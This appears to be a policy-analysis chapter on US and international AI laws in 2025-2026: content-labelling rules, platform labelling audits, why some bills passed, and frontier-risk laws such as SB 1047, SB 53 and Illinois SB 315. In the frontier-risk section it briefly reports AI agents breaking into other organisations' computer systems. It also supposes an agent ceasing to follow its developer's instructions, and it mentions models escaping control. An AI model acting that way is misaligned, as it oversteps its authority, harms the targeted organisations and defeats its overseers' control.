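California passed its labelling law, SB 942, in 2024 and has amended it twice. The original applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users and would have started in January 2026. AB 853, passed in 2025, moved the start to the same day as the EU's and added duties for other companies. From 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that omits the required marks. New cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state from 2028 will have to mark genuine recordings by default, where feasible, so that people can recognise them as authentic.

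SB 1000 rewrote the developers' duties on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. It removed the million-user threshold, so small developers now have to comply. It also removed a duty to offer users a visible label, which had been in force for eight weeks, but kept hidden marks compulsory.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a campaign group, told the committee that a visible label was the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. TechNet, which represents technology companies, called such labels unfeasible and praised the emphasis on hidden marks. Becker's worry about false confidence in unlabelled content is a good reason not to rely on visible labels alone, but it doesn't fully justify taking away users' option to add one. Hidden marks help the public only if platforms show them, which California doesn't require until 2027.

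Disability Rights California raised a different problem, which affects people who use AI voices in everyday conversation because they cannot speak. A mark on that audio could make their own words seem synthetic and reveal their disability. Legislators gave systems designed mainly as assistive technology an exemption until 2029.

The law is also lenient with developers that license their models to others. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to end the licence or warn the licensee. A warned licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Developers don't have to check what their licensees do, so many violations may go undetected.

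Government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation of California's AI disclosure rules, and each day of a violation counts separately. If a court treated a missing marking system as one violation a day, 100 days would cost $500,000, a small sum for a large AI company. Users can't sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

### Rules in other states and in Asia

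The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) is weaker than California's law. It requires provenance data only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable" and treats the use of a common standard such as C2PA's as enough protection against tampering. Earlier drafts would also have required a detection tool, according to the legislature's *Senate Bill Report*. Utah's law is closer to California's. It lets the attorney general collect a $2,500 fee on top of a daily penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

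| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI developers; professional users | Machine-readable marks; visible labels on deepfakes | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2026 (December for marks from older systems) |
| California SB 942, as amended | AI developers; later platforms and device makers | Hidden marks and a checking tool; showing marks to users | $5,000 per violation per day | August 2026, in stages to 2028 |
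| Washington HB 1170 | Developers with over 1 million monthly users | Provenance data, where reasonable | Set by the consumer protection act | February 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Visible labels and metadata | Set by existing internet laws | September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Labels on AI output, clearer ones if it looks real | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |
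| India's amended IT rules | AI services and platforms | Visible labels and metadata | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | February 2026 |

China gives platforms the most work. A platform must check each upload's metadata and label the content as AI-made if the metadata marks it that way. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the content AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If both are missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-made. An AI service can still give a user a copy without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. In April 2026 China's internet regulator warned three ByteDance-owned AI services over missing labels and ordered fixes, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide from an advertising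 company.

South Korea's rules apply to businesses that provide AI, but not to people who only use it. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so the penalty has had little force so far.

In India, large social platforms must ask uploaders whether AI made their content, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the content if it is AI-made. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its protection from lawsuits over what users post, which could cost far more than a fixed fine. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture.

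### How often platforms label AI-made posts

The best data on platforms comes from *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, by Indicator, a news outlet that covers digital deception. Indicator's reporters published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

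Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. The table is based on Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Platform | Share of AI-made test posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. These were fairly easy cases, because the testers used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all promised to help identify AI content. Labelling rates for deceptive posts in general are probably lower, because someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark.

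In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded one AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and its notice was easy to miss. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* examined a sample of misleading posts already in circulation. Those with AI-made images or video had about 34 million views, 69 percent of them on TikTok, and most of these posts had no label.

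The audits show what platforms did voluntarily, since California's duties for platforms had not begun. AI developers' legal duties began earlier. In August 2026, days after the California and EU rules took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested the detection tools that developers now have to provide. They found tools for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the tools (*Indicator's AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Some of the other seven companies may have been relying on the EU's grace period, but California's law had none.

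### Do labels change what people believe?

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested visible labels on misleading AI-made images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the claims that came with the images. Labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with the post.

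Labels seem less effective against written arguments. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written the messages did not significantly change how persuasive they were, although nearly all the readers who saw a label believed it.

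The two results are compatible. Learning that AI made a picture removes the reason to believe that the event it shows happened, but an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it. This suggests that labels will help more with faked news photos than with AI-written propaganda, which California's and Washington's laws don't cover.

Labels probably have a smaller effect in practice than in experiments, where everyone assigned a label sees it. If platforms label a third of AI-made posts, the average effect across all AI-made posts would be about a third as large, and even smaller if people come to trust unlabelled posts more.

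### Why labelling spread so widely

A company can usually obey a labelling rule without withdrawing a product, refusing a customer or delaying a new model, whereas Minnesota's nudification ban and New York's chatbot law prohibit certain features. Rules that require hidden marks are milder still, because most users never notice the marks. They may also be more likely to survive a legal challenge. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a law on election deepfakes failed in court partly because its compulsory label would have filled the screen.

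Much of the technology predates the laws. Companies had already applied billions of machine-readable labels by March 2026, according to Indicator. A company that adopts C2PA's standard can use much of the same system in California, Washington and the EU, so complying with each additional law costs less than complying with the first. The experts who chaired the EU code's working group on marking called the code's rules "aligned" with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

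Industry opposition was correspondingly weak. SB 942 passed California's Senate 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 942* (2024). SB 1000 had no registered opponents when the committee considered it in June 2026, and TechNet offered to support it if legislators made further changes. The vote was closer in Washington, where HB 1170 passed the House 55 to 38, but that law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that critics of the chatbot law the governor signed at around the same time objected to the private lawsuits it allows.

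Meta's choices in Europe suggest that a company may find labelling easier to accept than broader duties. Meta signed the labelling code but refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI, which also covers copyright, safety and security. It said the 2025 code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI, by contrast, signed the safety chapter of the 2025 code but has not signed the labelling code.

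*The Rise of AI Transparency Laws* (2026), from a company that sells AI-detection software, counts 123 binding AI transparency rules worldwide by July 2026. The total includes rules that require chatbots to be disclosed as well as rules that require content to be labelled.

### Labels and highly capable AI

Labels could help create the well-informed public that Plan A relies on, but they would add little to its main safeguards. Plan A's auditors could not use even perfect labels to find out what a model can do or whether its developer is training a more capable one.

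The EU's guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, come somewhat closer to addressing how to control AI. Reed Smith reports that an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. Developers must build in this disclosure wherever the agent is reasonably likely to deal directly with a person. Someone who receives a suspicious request from an agent would then know whom to hold responsible. The rule would help much less if an agent stopped following its developer's instructions, since it might also stop identifying itself.

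## Why did these bills pass when others failed?

The AI bills that passed mostly required things that companies could afford. Data center laws are the clearest exception, probably because many voters blame data centers for their own electricity bills. Harms that voters can see, the usual explanation for AI laws, do seem to get bills introduced, but several bills about well-known harms have stalled for years.

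### Three theories of how problems become laws

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why Congress takes up some subjects and ignores others. He described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A bill has its best chance when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

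The TAKE IT DOWN Act fits this account well. Schoolgirls and their parents had made sexual deepfakes a recognised problem, state laws on "revenge porn" provided wording that courts had already upheld, and Melania Trump's support probably made it easier for House leaders to schedule a vote.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect legislation. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such an event gives people who already wanted change a chance to push for it. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

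James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by who pays and who gains.

| | A few people gain | Many people gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: an advocate has to rouse the public |
| **Many pay** | Client politics: the policy passes quietly | Majoritarian politics: public opinion matters most |

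Chatbot laws are an example of what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. They benefit millions of families, while a few companies bear the cost of complying. Wilson thought such policies were hard to pass because each company has more reason to organise than each family does. They pass when someone makes the public care, as Megan Garcia and Maria Raine did after their sons' deaths.

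### Focusing events produced bills more reliably than laws

Parents' stories helped put chatbots on the agenda. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* describes legislators making the subject a top priority after hearing from parents of teenagers who had died by suicide.

The number of chatbot bills rose about tenfold from 2025 to 2026, but the share that became law fell, so publicity does not seem to have made each bill more likely to pass. The fall is partly to be expected, since several legislators in a state may introduce similar bills when only one can become law. Still, it suggests that visible harm mainly affects how many bills legislators introduce.

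The Grok episode of January 2026 is a better test of Birkland's theory than the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, which most people learned about from lawsuits filed months later. The Grok episode was sudden, it hurt particular women and children, and anyone on X could watch it happen. Within weeks, Britain brought its offence of creating intimate deepfakes into force. The US Senate quickly passed the DEFIANCE Act for a second time. The bill, which would let deepfake victims sue, has stalled in the House again.

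### Six conditions that might help a bill pass

Taken together, the three theories and the cases suggest six conditions:

- **Identifiable victims.** Particular people can describe what happened to them.
- **A specific duty.** A company can tell in advance what would satisfy the law.
- **An existing enforcer.** Prosecutors, courts or an agency can apply the law without Congress or a state creating a new body.
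- **Support in both parties.**
- **A tolerable cost.** The largest companies affected can comply without giving up much revenue.
- **Safety from federal challenge.** This applies only to state laws.

The table scores seven cases. "Partly" under "Federal challenge" means that President Trump's December 2025 order exempted the subject from one kind of federal action but not from others.

| Case | Victims | Specific duty | Enforcer | Both parties | Tolerable cost | Federal safety | Outcome |
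|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Passed |
| DEFIANCE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Stalled in the House |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | – | Stalled |
| State chatbot laws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 14 passed by July 2026 |
| California's labelling law | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Passed |
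| State rules on data centers' power and water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Passed in several states |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Passed, then replaced |

These scores are judgements, and scoring cases after their outcomes are known tends to produce the expected pattern. The table is therefore better at ruling conditions out than at proving that they matter. California's labelling law passed with no particular victim behind it, so a bill doesn't need one. The DEFIANCE Act meets every condition that applies to it but still hasn't passed, so meeting them doesn't guarantee passage. One obvious difference is that the First Lady had made the TAKE IT DOWN Act her cause.

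An enforcer already existed in all seven cases. These cases can't show whether a bill needs one to pass or whether the pattern only reflects how easy it is to assign a new law to an attorney general.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act is a bill about social media, including the algorithms that choose what children see. It would make companies give minors the safest and most private settings by default and change features that encourage compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House, where Republicans rewrote it at least three times (The Washington Times, 2026). A new Senate version followed in May 2025 with more than 75 co-sponsors (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Forty state attorneys general from both parties endorsed the Senate bill in February 2026 (Kelley Drye, *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*).

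The main dispute is over a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms that come from their design. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) gives endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations as examples of such design. House Republicans dropped the duty partly to protect the bill from legal challenges. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a package without it, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 (EDUCAUSE, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*). The same day, the Senate sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026).

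Earlier versions of the House bill would have overridden state laws on children's online safety. The Record reports that negotiators removed that provision in June, after talks in which bereaved parents played a pivotal role. But the same parents could not get the duty of care into the bill.

Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, this bill protects children whose parents can speak for them, passed the Senate without serious opposition, and relies on the Federal Trade Commission. But its duty of care is vaguer and more expensive for platforms. A platform can easily tell whether it removed a picture within 48 hours, whereas it can't be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable care in designing a feed. Changing the feed could also reduce the time people spend on the platform, and so its revenue. Because the two bills differ in both ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered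 more.

### Colorado's retreat on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take care to avoid discrimination, and required those organisations to set up risk-management programmes. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session, and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose.

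In 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Just over two weeks later, the legislature finished passing a replacement, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law drops the duty of care. It relies mainly on disclosure and existing anti-discrimination law (Future of Privacy Forum, *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*). It takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

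When software discriminates against people, they rarely know it. A rejected job applicant usually can't find out whether an AI system ranked the applications, let alone whether it ranked equally qualified people of another race higher. The girls in Aledo, by contrast, knew what a classmate had done to them. A discrimination bill therefore has fewer people to testify for it.

The law also had more opponents, because it would have imposed costs on employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals across the state as well as on AI companies. Under Wilson's theory, costs spread this widely should provoke less resistance than costs concentrated on a few firms, but that seems wrong here. Many of those who would have paid were local employers, whom state legislators have good reason to listen to.

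Polis had doubts about the law in 2024, and attempts to amend it began before Trump's order, so federal pressure can't have started the retreat, though it may have hastened the repeal. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites general worries about overregulation, seen in the federal campaign against state laws and in the EU's delays to its own AI Act. These worries led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the changes.

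But Colorado did pass the original law, even though an existing enforcer was the only one of the six conditions that would have predicted it. Voters don't seem to have punished everyone who backed it. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) notes that Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored the law, won a Republican-held seat in Congress in November 2026 on a platform that included AI accountability.

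### Data centers: a slow, local harm

The tax breaks that states long gave data centers were client politics in Wilson's sense, because a few companies gained a lot and each taxpayer lost very little. Then electricity bills rose, and a cost that had gone unnoticed became visible on monthly statements. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) cites a University of Houston survey in which 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill.

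States led by both parties responded to data centers and other large electricity users in 2026. Oklahoma has a law on charging large customers for the costs they cause, and according to Brennen, Alabama's utility regulator now reviews contracts for very large electricity users. Both states could use regulators they already had. Maine's legislature went further and passed a moratorium on new data centers, but the governor vetoed it. The moratorium was a clear requirement, so the veto suggests that a bill with a specific duty can still fail if the duty is expensive enough.

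Voters were less cautious than governors. On 3 November 2026 they decided 47 local measures on data centers, by Lundry's count, and the side favouring restrictions won 46, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, uses a list of 41 measures and also finds one exception. The measures covered different questions, and the results depended a good deal on how concrete each question was.

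| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers at all (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| A procedure, with no mention of data centers | 5 | 51% |

New Jersey voters were also more opposed to data centers closer to home. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which they split 40 percent to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

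No single disaster set off the opposition to data centers, which counts against the view that AI laws need a focusing event. A gradual harm seems to have much the same effect if people can blame it on a building near their home.

Agreement among voters does not always lead to agreement in Congress. In CBS News' exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but the parties in Congress are further apart on the issue. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member on AI policy from 1, for sceptics, to 5, for boosters. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, whereas the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

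### Did Trump's executive order steer the states?

The White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told officials to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws. The draft could not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data center infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Brennen thinks these exceptions may have influenced what states passed in 2026, because chatbots and data centers both fell under them.

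The order's exemption for child safety covered only the proposed bill. The order also created a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Neither provision exempts child safety, so a state that passed a chatbot law might still have been sued or lost some of that money.

The numbers only weakly support Brennen's suggestion. States had passed 27 data center laws by 1 July 2025 and 28 by the same date in 2026, while the number of AI laws fell slightly. If the order had pushed legislators towards protected subjects, one might expect a larger rise in data center laws. Their content did change, however, from tax breaks to restrictions. Republican-led states also passed laws on subjects the order didn't protect, such as Iowa's on health insurers and Nebraska's on pricing.

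There was no clear relationship between the broadband money a state could lose and whether it passed an AI law either. In July, states that had passed no AI law in 2026 had an average of $921 million in broadband funding, compared with $742 million for states that had passed one. This difference doesn't show that states with more to lose held back, because California alone was large enough to reverse it. Brennen calculated that once California passed an AI law, as it later did, the average would be $780 million for states without a law and $874 million for states with one.

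Chatbot bills are the most plausible case of the order's influence. Only California and New York, both Democratic, passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025. Eight Republican-controlled states passed these or similar laws in 2026, and the order may have reassured legislators there that they weren't defying the president. The Raines' lawsuit and parents' testimony reached the same legislators in the same months, so their influence is very hard to separate from the order's.

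### Cost seems to matter more than precision

Bills that impose a specific duty usually also impose a tolerable cost, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. California's two attempts at strict chatbot rules, which concerned the same kind of victim, also fit this pattern. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which in effect required a guarantee of safety, but signed SB 1119, which required reasonable measures and had OpenAI's support.

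A few bills were vague or expensive, but not both. Washington's labelling law, which passed, requires provenance data only where "commercially and technically reasonable", a vague standard that makes the law cheaper for companies. Maine's moratorium was precise but expensive, and it failed. These cases suggest that companies and governors object to vague duties mainly when the vagueness could cost a lot, as with the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act.

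Bills that impose high costs on companies can still pass. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification tools that led xAI to sue, and New York's 2026 chatbot law prohibits features that companies use to keep customers. In both states, the companies that would have to pay employ relatively few voters compared with the employers and hospitals that Colorado's law covered. This suggests refining Wilson's theory so that the total cost matters less than whether those paying it have influence over legislators. These are only two examples, and New York has a large technology industry, so the idea needs better evidence.

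Support from both parties seems nearly essential in Congress, where most bills need 60 Senate votes, but it doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. The Kids Online Safety Act hasn't become law despite having more than 75 co-sponsors. Bipartisan support matters less in the many states where one party controls both chambers and the governor's office.

### What people worry about, and which rules they support

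Public concern about AI is broad and doesn't closely match the laws that passed. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. Two thirds were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 56 percent about job losses and 55 percent about biased decisions. Legislatures still abandoned the approach of Colorado's law, which addressed biased decisions.

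Labelling has stronger support. In a second Pew survey, of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text.

People also support safety rules in general. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI quickly with fewer rules. The question didn't define safety, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from stolen passwords to human extinction.

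In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults, and 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and chose the wording, and most respondents had probably given the subject little thought. Even so, if majorities favour both limits on superhuman AI and labels on pictures, public support can't explain why legislatures passed far more laws about pictures.

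By 2026 much of the polling was about data centers. A Gallup survey in May, reported by Newsweek, found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. In June, few people said they knew a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*. An AP-NORC poll published in September found that concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the past year (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

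### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

After the midterm elections, several commentators cited an NBC exit poll as evidence that AI had become a major electoral issue. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in that poll rated AI and data centers as crucial or a major factor in their choice of a candidate for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result can't distinguish voters who were angry about their electricity bills from voters who feared superintelligence.

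Other surveys got very different results by asking differently. The pollster TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in October and split them at random into two groups. It asked one group how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced them at all. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Cygnal's figure below comes from Mills, and the other results come from either Lundry or Reason.

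| Survey, 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first group | How much data centers influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor | 56% crucial or major |
| TrueDot, second group | Whether data centers influenced their vote at all, then how much | 33% influenced |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as a factor | About 25% "crucial" |
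| TrueDot, all voters | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

In TrueDot's experiment, wording alone moved the result by 24 points. More people say that something mattered when a pollster asks how much it mattered than when the pollster first asks whether it mattered at all. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but NBC's October poll found the same 3 percent when it asked about the most important issue.

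Even in NBC's exit poll, AI and data centers ranked well behind government corruption (90 percent) and the cost of living (89 percent). When TrueDot also asked what worried people about data centers, higher electricity bills came first at 23 percent, while harms from AI itself tied with strain on the grid at 15 percent. Most opposition to data centers was apparently not about harms from AI.

The results of individual races are just as hard to interpret. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling Jon Husted, who had sponsored one of the Senate's chatbot bills, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had pro-AI records. The whole party did badly that year, so this count means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. Reason's *It was a data center election after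 all* (2026) notes that Democrats whose advertisements featured data centers tended to do worse than Democrats whose advertisements didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats would have had less to gain from attacking the centers.

Cygnal's poll shows how an issue can matter to legislators without deciding many votes. AI ranked last among the reasons people gave for their choice. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So a legislator who votes for an AI law probably pleases most voters a little and loses hardly any. That is enough to pass a bill that few people oppose, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it helps much less when large companies or local employers are determined to stop a bill, because few voters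 would punish a legislator for letting it fail.

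## How did the existing frontier-risk laws get passed?

Frontier-risk laws passed only after legislators dropped provisions that would have let a state stop a dangerous model. California's legislature passed a bill with such provisions, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The later laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, and several company leaders called for a slowdown. By early December these events had led to a voluntary accord and many proposals, but work on all the frontier-risk laws enacted that year had begun before the events.

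### SB 1047, passed and vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, came closer than any later state law to the controls that transition plans call for. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. An early version, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, would also have required outside audits and created a state Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Companies running large computer clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off a training run.

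Wiener softened the bill over the summer, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. Amendments replaced the division with a smaller Board of Frontier Models (TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to make their models safe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they were safe (IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*). Other amendments removed the penalty of perjury and limited the attorney general's power to sue (ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*). A co-sponsor still supported the bill, but told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened it.

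Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", without formally endorsing it. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government (Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024)). Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, while Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it. One opponent quoted by ABC News said California shouldn't hold back its leading industry "over a theoretical scenario".

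The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 45 to 15, while *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, gives 49 to 15. The difference may come from members who added their votes after the roll call, which the Assembly allows.

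Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by Sen. Scott Wiener's office.

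### SB 53, a year later

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Particle's *California Lawmakers Pass SB 53, Sending AI Transparency Bill to Newsom* calls it a narrower successor with "no kill switch". The law requires large developers to disclose their safety practices, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It also keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster. Trade groups and several major companies still opposed the narrower bill, but Anthropic backed it.

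Newsom's objection in vetoing SB 1047, that a law aimed at the largest models gives false security, also applies to SB 53. SB 53 too covers only very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and amendments reserved the heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differ much more in what they require. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing what it does about catastrophic risk and keeping to it. SB 1047 could also have made the developer liable for harm its models caused, or for an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)).

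SB 53 may differ less from SB 1047 than it seems. Mowshowitz argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of SB 1047's requirements amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. On that reading, SB 53 kept most of the bill and dropped the few parts that could alarm a governor or a company.

### New York and Illinois follow the template

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in late 2025. Engine reports that an amended version closely follows California's SB 53. Illinois copied both states in 2026 and added yearly audits. The table is based mainly on a comparison in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

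| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at immediate risk |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

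In Illinois, a risk also counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage. In all three states, the danger must come from a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House followed on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill throughout. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, although the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws.

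The main dispute was over audits. TechNet, an industry association, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Legislators kept the audits but delayed them from 2027 to 2028, specified the qualifications auditors need, added protections for company secrets, and clarified that private citizens can't sue.

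The auditor checks only whether a developer obeys the Act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, points out that a company could follow its framework completely and still release something risky. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge the models themselves next.

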